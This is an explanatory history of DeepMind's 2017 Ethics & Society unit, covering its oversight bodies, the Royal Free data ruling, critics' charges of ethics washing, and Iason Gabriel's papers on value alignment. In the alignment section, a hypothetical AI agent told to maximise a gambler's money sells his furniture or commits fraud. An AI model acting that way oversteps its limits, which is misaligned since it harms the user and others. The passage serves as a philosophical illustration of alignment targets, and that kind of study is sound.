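# DeepMind Ethics &amp; Society: the 2017 research unit and what became of it

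## DeepMind's promises of oversight and the launch of the unit, 2014 to 2017

DeepMind Ethics & Society was a research unit at DeepMind, the London artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory that Google bought in 2014. DeepMind launched it in October 2017 to study how AI affects people and societies. The unit began with eight staff and six unpaid outside advisers, whom DeepMind called fellows. DeepMind did not announce that the unit would have any power over products. The unit's name fell out of use within a few years, but some of its researchers kept publishing about the same questions.

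By 2017 DeepMind already had two other oversight bodies. Google had agreed to an internal ethics board when it bought the company, and in 2016 DeepMind had appointed an outside panel to scrutinise its health business. The board, the panel and the new research unit had little in common in their members or powers.

### The purchase and the 2014 ethics board

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. Hassabis had designed computer games and trained as a neuroscientist, and Legg was a machine learning researcher. According to the Berggruen Institute's profile *Mustafa Suleyman*, Suleyman dropped out of Oxford at 19 to help set up a telephone counselling service and later worked as a policy officer for Ken Livingstone, then Mayor of London.

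A shortage of money pushed the founders towards a sale. Sebastian Mallaby tells the story in *The Infinity Machine*, his history of the company, summarised in a *Book review* on the forum LessWrong. The investor Peter Thiel had stopped putting money in by late 2012. Facebook offered more than Google, but Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power. Google confirmed the purchase on 27 January 2014 without giving a price. The news agency AFP cited reports of $400 million to $500 million in *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014), while the Berggruen Institute puts the price at $650 million.

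The public learned of the ethics board from the news site The Information, which reported that Google would set one up as part of its deal to buy DeepMind. Other outlets repeated the report, including the Christian Science Monitor in *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind*. Google did not explain what the board was for. Within days, Lin and Selinger (2014) asked in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board* what had worried DeepMind so much that it insisted on one. They wrote that the board might be a basic precaution or a last attempt to save humanity from extinction, and that Google might have bought DeepMind just to improve its search results.

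A fuller description of the board's remit came only in 2019. The journalist Hal Hodson then reported in *1843*, a magazine published by The Economist, that the sale had come with a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which gave the board control over any AGI that DeepMind built. If that is right, the board was on paper the strongest check DeepMind ever had, but it was a check on a technology that did not yet exist. It would not obviously have covered a hospital app or an advertising tool. (The founders also said they had obtained limits on military use of their work.)

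Only one of the board's meetings has been described in detail. It took place in August 2015 at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Those attending included Musk, who had invested in DeepMind and tried to buy it in 2014, and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn. In a passage quoted by the LessWrong reviewer, Mallaby writes that the two men came as trusted guests, learned what DeepMind was planning and then used that knowledge against Hassabis, which he calls a "double-cross". That December Musk helped to found OpenAI, a rival laboratory, with Hoffman among its early backers. This is largely Hassabis's side of the story, and Musk had been denouncing DeepMind well before the meeting. Even so, Musk and Hoffman were poor choices as overseers because they were about to fund a competitor, whatever they intended when they accepted the invitation.

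The board's later history is unclear. A magazine profile from spring 2016, excerpted on a technology blog by pbokelly (2016), described an internal board of philosophers, lawyers and businesspeople. Hassabis said that DeepMind would probably disclose their names "shortly", but it did not. He also said that he was trying to convene a similar external board for several companies to share. Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI's potential impact on society* (2017) dates the board's first convening to early 2016, which does not fit a meeting in August 2015 unless DeepMind had started again with new members. TechCentral.ie's *Google's DeepMind launches ethics unit* (2017) quotes the Guardian's finding that DeepMind had "consistently refused to say who is on the board" and would not confirm that the board had ever officially met.

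Critics objected to the secrecy because, without a membership list, outsiders could not check the members for conflicts of interest or find out what, if anything, they had decided. Natasha Lomas of TechCrunch was still arguing in October 2017, as Silicon Republic reported, that DeepMind should publish the names or at least say why it would not.

### The Royal Free case and the Independent Review Panel

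While the board stayed out of public view, DeepMind ran into trouble over its use of patient records. On 30 September 2015 the Royal Free NHS Foundation Trust, which runs hospitals in London, signed an agreement with Google UK Limited, an affiliate of DeepMind. Under the agreement, according to Inside Privacy's *UK hospital DeepMind trial failed to comply with UK data protection law*, DeepMind would process about 1.6 million partial patient records containing identifiable information on people who had come for treatment in the previous five years. The purpose was to test Streams, an app that alerts doctors and nurses to signs of acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function.

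The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, investigated and published its finding on 3 July 2017. The ICO's legal record, *Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust* (2017), states that the hospital trust broke the Data Protection Act by the way it handed patients' details to DeepMind. The Act placed the main duties on the data controller, the body that decides why and how to use personal data. The trust was the controller, and DeepMind was processing the records on its behalf.

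The law firm HSF Kramer, in *Google DeepMind trial failed to comply with data protection law* (2017), counted breaches of at least four of the Act's principles. The central failing was that the trust had not adequately told patients that their records would go into a safety test. Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, did not object to the technology as such; innovation, she said in remarks that Digital Health reported, need not mean "the erosion of fundamental privacy rights". She asked the trust to sign an undertaking. Patient Safety Learning's *Royal Free* (2017) lists its four demands:

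- establish a proper legal basis for the DeepMind project and for any future trial;
- set out how the trust would keep its duty of confidence to patients in future trials;
- complete a privacy impact assessment;
- commission an audit of the trial, which the Commissioner could publish.

All four fell on the hospital. Later coverage often failed to make this distinction. For example, SiliconANGLE's *Following health data controversy, Google's DeepMind forms AI ethics unit* (2017) describes DeepMind as criticized for a project that "violated regulations on processing patient records". That description of the project is accurate, but it doesn't identify who broke the law.

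The ruling made no finding against DeepMind, but the company admitted that it had made mistakes. In a post the same day, Suleyman and Dominic King, a surgeon on the health team, wrote that DeepMind had underestimated the complexity of the National Health Service (NHS) and of the rules on patient data. They said it had concentrated on tools that clinicians wanted and had neglected its accountability to patients and the public.

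By then the health business had its own oversight body, the Independent Review Panel, which DeepMind had set up in 2016. Its members were unpaid public figures, including Richard Horton, the editor of the medical journal The Lancet, and Mike Bracken, a former head of the UK government's digital service. The panel could question staff, examine how DeepMind Health handled data, commission outside audits with DeepMind's money, and publish an annual report. It could not stop a project and could penalize DeepMind only by embarrassing it.

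Its first report came out in the same week as the ICO's ruling. The reviewers did not find that DeepMind had broken its data agreement with the Royal Free, but they criticised the original deal as unclear and the company for doing so little to explain itself to the public. DeepMind seems to have accepted some of this criticism. Its review of the year, *2017* (2017), described workshops with patients and carers and a planned "verifiable data audit", a technical way of building trust into its systems. By then the company had agreements with four NHS trusts for Streams.

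In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google's new health division, and the panel that had monitored DeepMind's health business closed.

### The launch of October 2017

On 3 October 2017, three months after the ruling, DeepMind announced the new unit in a blog post by its two leaders. Most of the press reported it the next day. Several reporters connected the announcement to the ruling, and TechCentral.ie expected it to go some way towards repairing DeepMind's public image. But according to AI Business, in *Google's DeepMind Forms New AI Ethics Group* (2017), the unit had been in development for 18 months. Work on it therefore began in about April 2016, more than a year before the ICO ruled, so the ruling cannot have been the original reason for it. The first press stories about the scale of the Royal Free data transfer also appeared that spring, however,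 and the controversy may well have shaped the plan as it developed.

Suleyman, who left DeepMind in 2019, was the unit's public champion. According to Mallaby, he had been the keenest of DeepMind's leaders to press Google for the 2014 board. He also ran the company's applied work, which brought its research to users. He told Wired that he wanted AI systems to be "our highest collective selves", respectful of human rights and of equality law. Science Trends' *Google's DeepMind launches AI ethics research unit* quotes him as saying that in a year he might look back and find things wrong with the unit, as he had with the health reviewers. He expected people to ask whether DeepMind was simply taking ethics in-house. He said he respected the "default skepticism" and shared some of the concerns behind it.

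Verity Harding and Sean Legassick led the unit. Harding had been a special adviser to Nick Clegg, the UK's deputy prime minister from 2010 to 2015, and then worked on policy for Google in the UK and Europe. Legassick was a technology consultant who had advised DeepMind on policy. Neither came from academic ethics, but their policy experience suited a unit that would deal with governments and campaigners as well as researchers.

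The unit started with eight staff and planned to grow to about 25 within a year. IBTimes UK's *Alphabet's DeepMind forms ethics research group* and SiliconANGLE both reported the figure of eight and said the first research would appear in 2018. Science Trends gives six staff, probably confusing them with the six fellows.

The launch post, *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society* (Legassick and Harding, 2017), gave the unit two aims. One was to help the people who build AI to act ethically in their work, and the other was to help society foresee and steer the technology's effects. The unit would do its own research and fund research elsewhere, involving people from the humanities, the social sciences and civil society alongside DeepMind's engineers. Legassick and Harding started from the premise that all AI applications should remain under "meaningful human control" and serve socially beneficial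 purposes. They wrote that what this meant in practice was a matter for research.

The post did not give the unit the right to review a product, delay a release or see a contract before DeepMind signed it. SiliconANGLE's reporter expected the team to write ethical guidelines for DeepMind's work and thought it could steer the company away from misusing its technology. Perhaps the unit could do so by persuasion, but under the announced terms it could decide only what to study, whom to fund and what to publish.

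### The six fellows

DeepMind's review of the year lists five of the six fellows: Nick Bostrom, Diane Coyle, Christiana Figueres, James Manyika and Jeffrey Sachs. It omits Edward Felten. The University of Manchester, where Coyle taught, kept a record of the New York Post's *Google creates ethics team to stop our future robot overlords* (2017), which lists all six but wrongly describes Bostrom as a physicist.

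Bostrom was an Oxford philosopher and director of the Future of Humanity Institute. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) had popularized the argument that advanced AI could escape human control. Felten was a computer scientist at Princeton who also taught public affairs and had served as a technology adviser in the Obama White House. Figueres had led the United Nations climate negotiations that produced the Paris Agreement in 2015.

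The other three worked on economic questions. Coyle was a professor of economics. Sachs, of Columbia University, worked on poverty and sustainable development and advised the United Nations. Manyika had the closest ties to business of the six. He chaired the McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consultancy McKinsey, which publishes on automation and jobs. McKinsey had joined the Partnership on AI, an industry body that DeepMind helped to found, a few months earlier.

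Telecompaper's *Google's DeepMind starts new, open, ethics unit* (2017), a summary of Wired's report, gives the best account of the fellows' terms. The fellows were unpaid and signed no non-disclosure agreements, which made it easier for them to criticise DeepMind. But the terms did not oblige DeepMind to listen. Legassick and Harding wrote of the fellows' "advice and guidance", and no account of the launch mentions a vote or a veto. Unpaid advisers with demanding jobs elsewhere also have limited time to find out what a company is doing, which makes their freedom to speak less useful.

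### Principles and research themes

The unit published five principles, which it had drawn up with the fellows, other academics and civil society groups. Science Trends paraphrases them most fully:

1. Social benefit: developers should build AI to serve the global social and environmental good.
2. Rigorous and evidence-based: the unit would open its research to peer review and critical feedback.
3. Transparent and open: it would disclose whom it worked with and funded, give grants without restrictions, and make no attempt to influence the results of studies it commissioned.
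4. Diverse and interdisciplinary: it would bring in many disciplines and points of view.
5. Collaborative and inclusive: it would support public as well as academic debate about AI.

The first principle is about AI systems, and the other four are about how to do research. The third is the most concrete, because an outsider could catch the unit breaking it. A grant with conditions attached, or a collaborator who hid DeepMind's funding, would clearly violate it. What would count as breaking the first principle is much less clear, as is who at DeepMind would have been accountable for it.

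Telecompaper lists six research themes. Each opened a broad question:

- **Privacy, transparency and fairness.** How can AI systems use personal data and make judgements about people without exposing them or discriminating against them? Legassick and Harding cited Julia Angwin's work on racism in criminal justice algorithms. She and her colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica had found that software for predicting reoffending wrongly marked black defendants as high risk about twice as often as white ones.
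- **Economic impacts.** Who gains and who loses as AI changes work?
- **Governance and accountability.** Who answers for what an AI system does, and under what rules?
- **Managing AI risk.** How can developers and governments prevent misuse and unintended harm?
- **AI morality and values.** Which values should an AI system act on, and who should choose them?
- **AI and the world's challenges.** How can AI help with problems such as climate change?

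The fellows fitted this list well: Bostrom for risk and values, Felten for governance, Coyle, Sachs and Manyika for economics, and Figueres for the last theme. But the range was very wide for eight people, and even for 25. Within the themes, the unit chose some narrower topics, including algorithmic bias, the future of work and lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. DeepMind held a public session on two of these topics at the Wired Live event that autumn. Participants included Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, and speakers from Human Rights Watch, the campaign group Article 36 and the British armed forces.

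### Other bodies with similar names and purposes

Telecompaper and Silicon Republic both state that the unit was separate from the long-promised 2014 ethics board, though a reader of the 2017 coverage could easily have confused the two. The launch did not reveal the board's members. By Hodson's account, the board had a contractual claim over DeepMind's most important future technology. The unit had named leaders and published principles, but no authority over any technology.

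The unit was also separate from the health panel, and DeepMind described the two separately in its review of the year. Science Trends reported that Horton and Bracken would review the unit's conclusions, but they were reviewers of DeepMind Health. No outside body had the job of inspecting the unit or reporting on it.

The Partnership on AI is a non-profit organisation for developing good practice in AI. TechCentral.ie lists DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and IBM among its founding members. DeepMind co-chaired it in 2017, when it gained 43 new members. It was an industry-wide body with no special responsibility for DeepMind.

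Some people in Britain were looking for an independent body to advise on data and AI. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, which advises on ethical questions in medicine and biology, considered whether the new unit could fill that role. It concluded that the unit would be an important source of knowledge but was "not going to provide" that kind of independent advice.

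## The unit at work, its critics and the end of its name, 2018 to 2021

In its first two years the unit did much of its visible work through other organisations. It paid for research and public events, and its leaders sat on panels with academics and campaigners.

### Partners and grants

The unit started with nine institutional partners, according to Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups*. The Verge's *DeepMind launches new research team to investigate AI ethics* (2017) named two of them: the AI Now Institute in New York, which studies the social consequences of AI, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. Wired UK's *DeepMind's new AI ethics unit is the company's next big move* (2017) named a third, the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences.

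DeepMind gave few details of its grants. Its undated web page *Safety and Ethics* mentions "unrestricted financial grants to several universities" but does not name the universities or give amounts. InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups, lists DeepMind among AI Now's past funders. The unit had promised unrestricted grants in its principles, but Wired UK reported that while DeepMind would always disclose that it had funded a project, it might keep the amount secret. That weakens the promise, because outsiders need the amount to judge how far a recipient depends on its donor. A research centre that gets half its budget from DeepMind may be less willing to criticise the company than one that gets a twentieth.

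The unit also worked with other organisations. Harding and Felten, one of the fellows, co-chaired the Partnership on AI's working group on fair, transparent and accountable AI. The group had 70 members from technology, academia and civil society, according to the Partnership's *"Fair, Transparent, and Accountable AI" Working Group launches in London*. In autumn 2018 DeepMind and Involve, a British organisation that promotes public participation in decisions, held three half-day roundtables for people who were already consulting the public about AI. The roundtables focused on automated decisions in public services. Involve's report, published in March 2019, said there was "little transparent debate" about the questions AI raised.

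### The citizens' jury

The best-documented project the unit paid for was a citizens' jury, in which a small group of ordinary people hears evidence on a policy question and works towards recommendations. The Royal Society for the encouragement of Arts, Manufactures and Commerce (RSA), a London charity, ran it under the name Forum for Ethical AI.

The RSA had announced a more ambitious plan, in which the two organisations would "co-produce" a series of events, including several juries on criminal justice and democratic debate. Its example of the second topic was the targeting of political adverts at voters. In the end there was one jury, on automated decision systems, which are computer systems that make decisions about people or help others to make them. The RSA chose this subject with its advisory board, and there is no sign that DeepMind asked for the change. Still, political advertising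 was the topic on the original list closest to Google's main business.

The RSA began with a survey of 2,074 adults, which the polling company YouGov ran online in April 2018. Balaram, Greenham and Leonard reported the results in *Artificial Intelligence* (2018) and thanked the unit for its support. Only 32% of respondents knew that organisations used AI to make decisions, and 9% knew of automated decision systems in criminal justice. Sixty per cent opposed such systems in the workplace and in criminal justice.

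The jury met on four days between May and October 2018 to consider the question "Under what conditions, if any, is it appropriate to use automated decision systems?" The RSA's *Democratising decisions about technology* (2019), the project's final report, describes how a market research company recruited between 25 and 29 people from across England and Wales, with a mix of ages, ethnic groups and incomes. The company also aimed for roughly equal numbers who felt positive, negative and neutral about technology. The RSA paid them £175 for the first weekend, £80 for the second session and £100 for the last.

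Jurors first discussed how they made decisions themselves, comparing choosing a savings account with deciding whether an elderly parent should go into residential care. A policy adviser from the Royal Society then explained data, algorithms and machine learning. Jurors tried out the voice assistant Siri, a drawing program and a Harry Potter chapter written with a predictive keyboard. Seeing how hard it was to perfect even one narrow application eased some jurors' fear of AGI. In all, they heard and questioned 24 expert witnesses. One juror asked about a system trained on past human decisions, "wouldn't the biases be inherent in the system?"

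The jurors then considered three uses:

- **Recruitment and promotion.** Jurors were open to letting software help decide on pay rises, because they hoped for an unbiased assessment. But they wanted to know the criteria, and asked whether software at a mostly white and male company would favour white men. Singh (2019), who co-wrote the final report, adds that some wanted an outside auditor to set and enforce rules for employers.
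- **Healthcare.** Most supported automated systems in the NHS, which they trusted and knew to be short of resources. They worried that machines would lack empathy and that insurers might get hold of patients' data.
- **Policing.** Jurors were much more suspicious of facial recognition, and some had little trust in the police. The RSA cited figures from the campaign group Big Brother Watch, which found that 91% of the matches made by South Wales Police's system were wrong.

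The jurors' answers seem to have depended at least as much on who would use a system as on how it worked. This was awkward for DeepMind, which had just been through the Royal Free affair, because better software alone would not have won back trust.

The jury set conditions for each stage of a system's life. Designers should train it on unbiased data, collect no more data than they need and share only anonymised records. Before the system is used, law and policy should specify who is responsible for testing and monitoring it, and independent outsiders should audit it. Once it is running, people should know that an organisation is using it on them, and should have a legal right to an explanation and an appeal. Jurors also insisted that a trained professional should make the decision, using the software's output only as advice.

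These conditions had some bite. DeepMind had received identifiable records from the Royal Free, and an arrangement like that would be hard to square with the demand for anonymised data. (The jurors were thinking of data for training systems, though, and an app that alerts a doctor to a particular patient has to know who the patient is.)

The jury had limits, which the RSA mostly acknowledged. The sample was not strictly representative. A general jury can also drown out minority views, so the RSA held two extra workshops on facial recognition with young men from ethnic minorities. RSA staff wrote up the discussions, although the jurors checked each summary at the next session.

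A reader commenting on the RSA announcement asked how independent the jury was of DeepMind, and the charity replied that its own team would run the project with a separate advisory board. The final report calls DeepMind the jury's commissioner and funder but states that the company had no part in designing or running it. That is a better arrangement than the "co-production" first announced, and the jury's demands for legal rights and outside audits suggest that its members were not deferring to the company.

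It is much less clear that the jury influenced DeepMind. The RSA's design called for institutions with power to respond "directly and publicly" to the jurors' conclusions, and its report warned that ignoring the results could damage public trust. The report says DeepMind published a blog post about its involvement, but neither the report nor DeepMind's page on safety and ethics names a product, contract or policy that the company changed as a result. By October 2019, when the report came out, DeepMind had also announced the transfer of its health team to Google, which left it with few public products that the conditions could apply to. The follow-up that Singh describes was with NHSX, the body then in charge of digital technology in the health service, on how to buy AI systems.

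The RSA's reports were also among the first publications to credit the unit. The Verge had reported that the unit would publish research from early 2018, but in 2018 and 2019 its most visible output came from partners like the RSA and Involve. The papers for which its own researchers became known appeared from 2020 onwards. Until then, DeepMind's critics had to judge the unit mainly by its structure, though two years is not long for a new team to produce academic work.

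### The charge of ethics washing

Criticism began as soon as DeepMind announced the unit. Quartz saw "no indication" that the unit would examine DeepMind's own work, and complained that big technology companies had spent a year making a show of ethics while producing little of value. Silicon Republic reported that Lomas of TechCrunch wanted DeepMind to name the members of the 2014 ethics board and objected to a company paying for research into the ethics of its own technology.

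Together, these objections make a serious case. DeepMind paid the unit's staff, picked its fellows and controlled its budget. The staff worked beside researchers and product teams but had no announced power to stop them. The 2014 board reportedly did have power, but it was secret. Suleyman told Wired UK that the board had some outside members and had been "reasonably successful", but that its subject was AGI, over a horizon of ten to thirty years. So neither body was known to have authority over the products DeepMind was building at the time. On this view, the company got public credit for its concern without giving up any control. It could also make criticism less likely by hiring some of the experts best able to judge it and funding others.

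Ben Wagner, who studies technology policy, was among the scholars making a more general version of the argument. In his essay *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018), he argued that companies were offering ethics as a softer alternative to law. His tests for telling serious efforts from empty ones included outside participation, independent oversight and openness about how decisions are made. The unit does well on outside participation, with its fellows, roundtables and jury. It fails on independent oversight, because no outsider had the job of checking its work. The test of openness hardly applies, because the unit made no decisions about products.

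The legal scholar Elettra Bietti accepted much of this criticism in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), but she thought some critics went too far by dismissing moral philosophy itself. She argued that ethical inquiry can still have value when companies misuse it. Her argument applies to the unit, whose researchers could do good philosophy even if DeepMind also benefited from the publicity.

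Coyle and Bostrom responded to the criticism. Coyle told Wired UK that she was free to say what she liked and that "there's no constraining agreement". Her work as a fellow was to review research, take part in workshops and give feedback. She thought that DeepMind was sincere and that critics could be "too cynical". She also argued that universities find it hard to start the interdisciplinary research that AI ethics needs because they reward people for staying within one discipline. Bostrom said that a single voice on these questions would be worrying, whether it came from a company, a government or "some nutty academic", but that there were many voices.

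Suleyman defended the unit by arguing that outside research often fails to reach the people who build things. He wanted anthropologists, sociologists and specialists in bias to work inside DeepMind, to give researchers and product teams feedback that no published paper could. This is probably the best argument for an in-house unit. An ethicist who knows about a project early may be able to change it easily, before anyone has put much into it. But the argument depends on engineers listening. DeepMind states that its ethicists and policy researchers "work closely with our AI research team" but gives no example of a project they changed.

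Coyle's reply answers the worry that DeepMind would silence its advisers, but not the complaint about power. There is little public evidence that DeepMind created the unit to head off a particular law, so the full charge of ethics washing is unproven. The narrower charge, that the company improved its reputation without accepting any new constraint, is much easier to support.

The AI Now Institute, one of the unit's early partners, later decided to refuse all corporate funding, including from the technology companies it studies. It has been independent since mid-2022 and maintains that no funder, past or present, has dictated its findings. Refusing corporate money can be sensible even if no donor has ever interfered, because readers don't have to wonder whether one did.

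### Two other company ethics bodies

Other companies were trying different arrangements. In July 2017, according to TechCentral.ie, Microsoft set up an internal, company-wide advisory panel called AI and Ethics in Engineering and Research. Like DeepMind's unit, it gave advice, but on the company's own business. Eric Horvitz, one of its leaders, said in 2018 that Microsoft had given up significant sales because of the panel's recommendations, the news site GeekWire reported. If so, the panel had a more direct effect on products than anything on record for DeepMind's unit, though it published much less.

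In March 2019 Google announced an outside ethics board, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, whose eight members were to meet four times that year. ITPro's *Google scraps embattled AI ethics board after a week* traces the council to the backlash over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for which Google had supplied AI. Members would have discussed questions such as whether Google should help improve military drones. Staff and others objected to the social views of one member, whom critics called anti-LGBTQ, and another member resigned. Google cancelled the council after little more than a week, as Vox's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (2019) reported.

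The council had no more formal power than DeepMind's fellows, and it collapsed before its first meeting. The unit lasted long enough to fund and publish work. But the company that created each of these three bodies could ignore its advice or close it.

### The talks on independence from Google

From autumn 2015, two years before the unit's launch, DeepMind's founders negotiated privately with Google for more independence. They wanted something that Google could not easily close. The outcome of the talks became public in May 2021, when the journalist Parmy Olson reported it in The Wall Street Journal.

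The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, which summarises Olson's findings, reports that one of the founders' proposals was to give DeepMind the legal structure of a nonprofit. They reasoned that no single company should control an AI as powerful as the one they hoped to build. In her book *Supremacy* (2024), Olson describes a related plan for a "global interest company", in which people from outside Google would have shared in the oversight. Either plan would have gone much further than the unit did, because it would have changed who had the legal right to make decisions.

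Google refused, telling DeepMind that a nonprofit structure made no sense after all the money Google had put in. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019 alone. In late April 2021 DeepMind told its staff that the talks were over. The Advanced Technology Review Council, a board made up mostly of senior Google executives, would oversee its future work. DeepMind told The Verge that it had explored different structures over the years and still had "operational autonomy".

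A board of senior executives can presumably stop a project, which the unit never could. But the board's members worked for the company whose projects they were reviewing, and the founders had spent more than five years trying to avoid leaving the decision to Google alone. They fought their owner over a legal structure in private, which suggests that DeepMind's ethics work was not only for appearances.

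### The departures and the end of the name

By the time the talks failed, the unit had lost Suleyman, its main sponsor among the founders. In August 2019 DeepMind confirmed that he was on leave. A spokeswoman told reporters that he was "taking time out right now after 10 hectic years" and gave no further reason, according to Fortune (2019). He had led the health group at the centre of the Royal Free affair and built it up to about 100 people. In December he announced that he would move to a policy job at Google.

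DeepMind's *The Podcast* (2019) still introduced Harding as the unit's co-lead in an episode released on 3 September. She later ran a project on AI and geopolitics at the University of Cambridge and wrote *AI Needs You* (2024), a book about how democracies have governed earlier technologies. It is unclear exactly when she and Legassick left the unit, or where he went next.

The end of the unit's name is just as hard to date. DeepMind does not appear to have announced a closure. The undated *Safety and Ethics* page has "Ethics & Society" as a heading under a broader title, next to technical safety, and refers in the present tense to "our team of ethicists and policy researchers". The Civic Tech Field Guide's *DeepMind Ethics & Society group* (2022), an entry in a directory of public-interest technology projects, marks the unit as "put to rest" and links to a copy of the unit's web page saved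 on 1 August 2019. The entry was added in February 2022 and last edited in July 2026, so the label could date from any time in between. It also wrongly gives 2018 as the founding year.

DeepMind's last firmly dated use of the name in these records is in the podcast of September 2019. The name probably faded over the next two years or so, as DeepMind stopped presenting its ethics researchers as a separate unit. Suleyman's departure may have hastened this, but no one at DeepMind has publicly given that as the reason. Some of the researchers stayed and kept publishing under DeepMind's own name.

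## What its researchers published on values and harms, 2020 to 2023

DeepMind's ethics researchers published their best-known papers while the unit's name was falling out of use, so it is hard to say how much of the work belongs to the unit. The bylines list DeepMind as an employer but do not name a team, and many of the papers have co-authors who worked elsewhere.

Of the papers published in this period, *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) can most reasonably be credited to the unit. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, was the only author. He thanked Legassick, the unit's co-lead, and four of its six fellows (Bostrom, Coyle, Felten and Manyika), as well as many of DeepMind's technical safety researchers and Shane Legg, one of the company's founders. People connected to the unit evidently helped with the paper, but so did many others at DeepMind. There is less reason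 to credit the unit with papers from 2022 and 2023, which are better described as the work of DeepMind's ethics researchers.

### What should an AI system align with?

Value alignment means making an AI system act according to human values. Gabriel divides the problem into two questions. The technical question is how to build values into a system so that it reliably acts on them. The normative question is which values to build in, and who has the right to choose them.

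Gabriel doubts what he calls the "simple thesis", that engineers can solve the technical problem first and load in whatever values people like later. His main example is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. This looks a lot like utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most happiness. It fits less well with theories of rights, because a right limits what anyone may do to a person, however much good would come of it. The choice of technique may therefore favour some moral views before anyone has debated them. Training a system on human behaviour doesn't avoid the problem, because someone still has to decide whose behaviour it should learn from.

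Gabriel then compares six possible targets for alignment. To see how they differ, suppose a man with a gambling habit gives an AI agent access to his bank account and tells it to make him as much money as possible by Friday.

- **Instructions.** An agent that took him literally might sell his furniture or commit fraud. Gabriel compares this with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched should turn to gold, and got exactly that.
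- **Expressed intentions.** A better agent would understand that he wants to keep his furniture and stay out of prison. But intentions can be foolish or harmful. If he means to stake the rent on a horse, this agent would help him do it.
- **Revealed preferences.** These are the preferences that his behaviour shows. The agent would find years of betting in his bank records and place more bets. Gabriel objects that people act out of addiction or ignorance, and that people who have had little often learn to want little.
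- **Informed preferences.** This agent would do what the man would want if he were rational and knew the odds, so it would probably stop betting. But a rational and well-informed man might still want to cheat his grandmother out of her savings.
- **Interests.** The agent would do what is objectively good for him, such as paying off his debts. Gabriel likes this option better, because people broadly agree that health, shelter and friendship are good for us. But stealing could also be in the man's interest, and that would not make it right.
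- **Values.** The agent would do what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it. It could help him earn money while refusing to ruin him or rob anyone else.

Gabriel prefers values because moral principles can combine the other targets. Such principles can let people direct an AI system while still forbidding it to do certain things. They can also cover matters the other targets tend to miss, such as animal welfare and the claims of future generations.

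Philosophers do not agree on whether objective values exist, but Gabriel argues that nobody needs to settle that dispute first, because an AI system would in practice have to follow people's beliefs about value. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) cites his paper in arguing that the field leaves moral values undefined, and also criticizes alignment research as vague and too concerned with technical components. The second criticism hardly applies to Gabriel, who wrote the paper to bring the normative question back in. The first has more force, because an engineer can't do much with "what society defines as right" until someone explains how society is supposed to decide.

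### Three ways to choose principles fairly

Gabriel tries to answer this by looking for fair ways to choose principles rather than for the one true moral theory. Even if somebody found that theory, he argues, they could not persuade everyone else, and building it into powerful machines would impose it on people who reasonably disagreed. His approach borrows heavily from the American political philosopher John Rawls.

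One way is to look for an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same principles for different reasons. Human rights are the best candidate, since people have defended them from African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. But the most widely accepted rights mainly forbid harm, which gives an AI system little guidance on what it should do. Rights to goods such as health care would give more guidance but have less support. Gabriel also considers published codes of AI ethics. A review of 84 of them found that they converged on principles such as fairness and transparency but differed on what these words meant. It also found that companies had written the largest share, and that Africa and much of Latin America were poorly represented.

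Another way to choose principles for AI is Rawls's veil of ignorance. People behind the veil don't know their own moral beliefs or their place in society, so they cannot favour themselves. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe and, he suggests more tentatively, open to human control. They might also oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. A strong version of this principle would require AI to benefit the world's worst-off people before it could count as aligned.

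The last way is to combine people's actual views, by adding up their preferences or by voting. Adding up preferences is limited by the impossibility theorems of the economist Kenneth Arrow and his successors, which show that any consistent rule for turning individual rankings into a collective one must break some reasonable-looking condition. Voting can make decisions legitimate, but someone has to decide who votes, where, and whether to count individuals or states.

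Gabriel does not choose between the three and suggests that people could combine them. None would let a company pick the values on its own. That conclusion is awkward for DeepMind, and the company deserves credit for letting an employee publish it, but the paper did not oblige DeepMind to do anything.

### Justice, society and conversation

Gabriel developed the argument in three further works. In the first, *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), he and Vafa Ghazavi point out that most technical researchers imagine one person directing one machine. They call for "social value alignment", meaning alignment with principles that the people affected by a system widely endorse. They also argue that technologists shape the choices open to everyone else, an idea that *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) takes up. Gabriel and Ghazavi conclude that technologists should ask early on whether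 to build a technology at all.

Gabriel was the sole author of *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Rawls had applied his principles of justice to the "basic structure" of society, which includes its constitution, property law and economy. Gabriel argues that AI now belongs to this structure wherever it helps to decide who gets bail, welfare or a loan. If so, the organisations that use it must justify it to the public on grounds that people with different beliefs could accept, not just by their own private goals. The systems must respect basic liberties, perhaps including a new right to privacy, and support fair equality of opportunity. They must also benefit the worst-off at least as much as any other possible design would. This last test is very demanding, because a welfare algorithm could improve on the old system and still fail if a different design would have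 helped the poorest more.

The argument depends on how far the basic structure extends, which is disputed. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* describes a "coercive account", on which only institutions with the force of law belong to it. On that account, Rawls's principles might not apply to a private lender's credit-scoring software at all. Gabriel relies on a broader reading, which includes any practice that profoundly affects people's lives. He adds that even activities outside the basic structure must not undermine just institutions. He also anticipates the objection that demanding public justification for more and more technology would crowd out private experiment. He replies that regulating practices that can interfere with people's freedom protects that freedom. This seems right for credit scoring, but less obviously right for a start-up with a hundred users.

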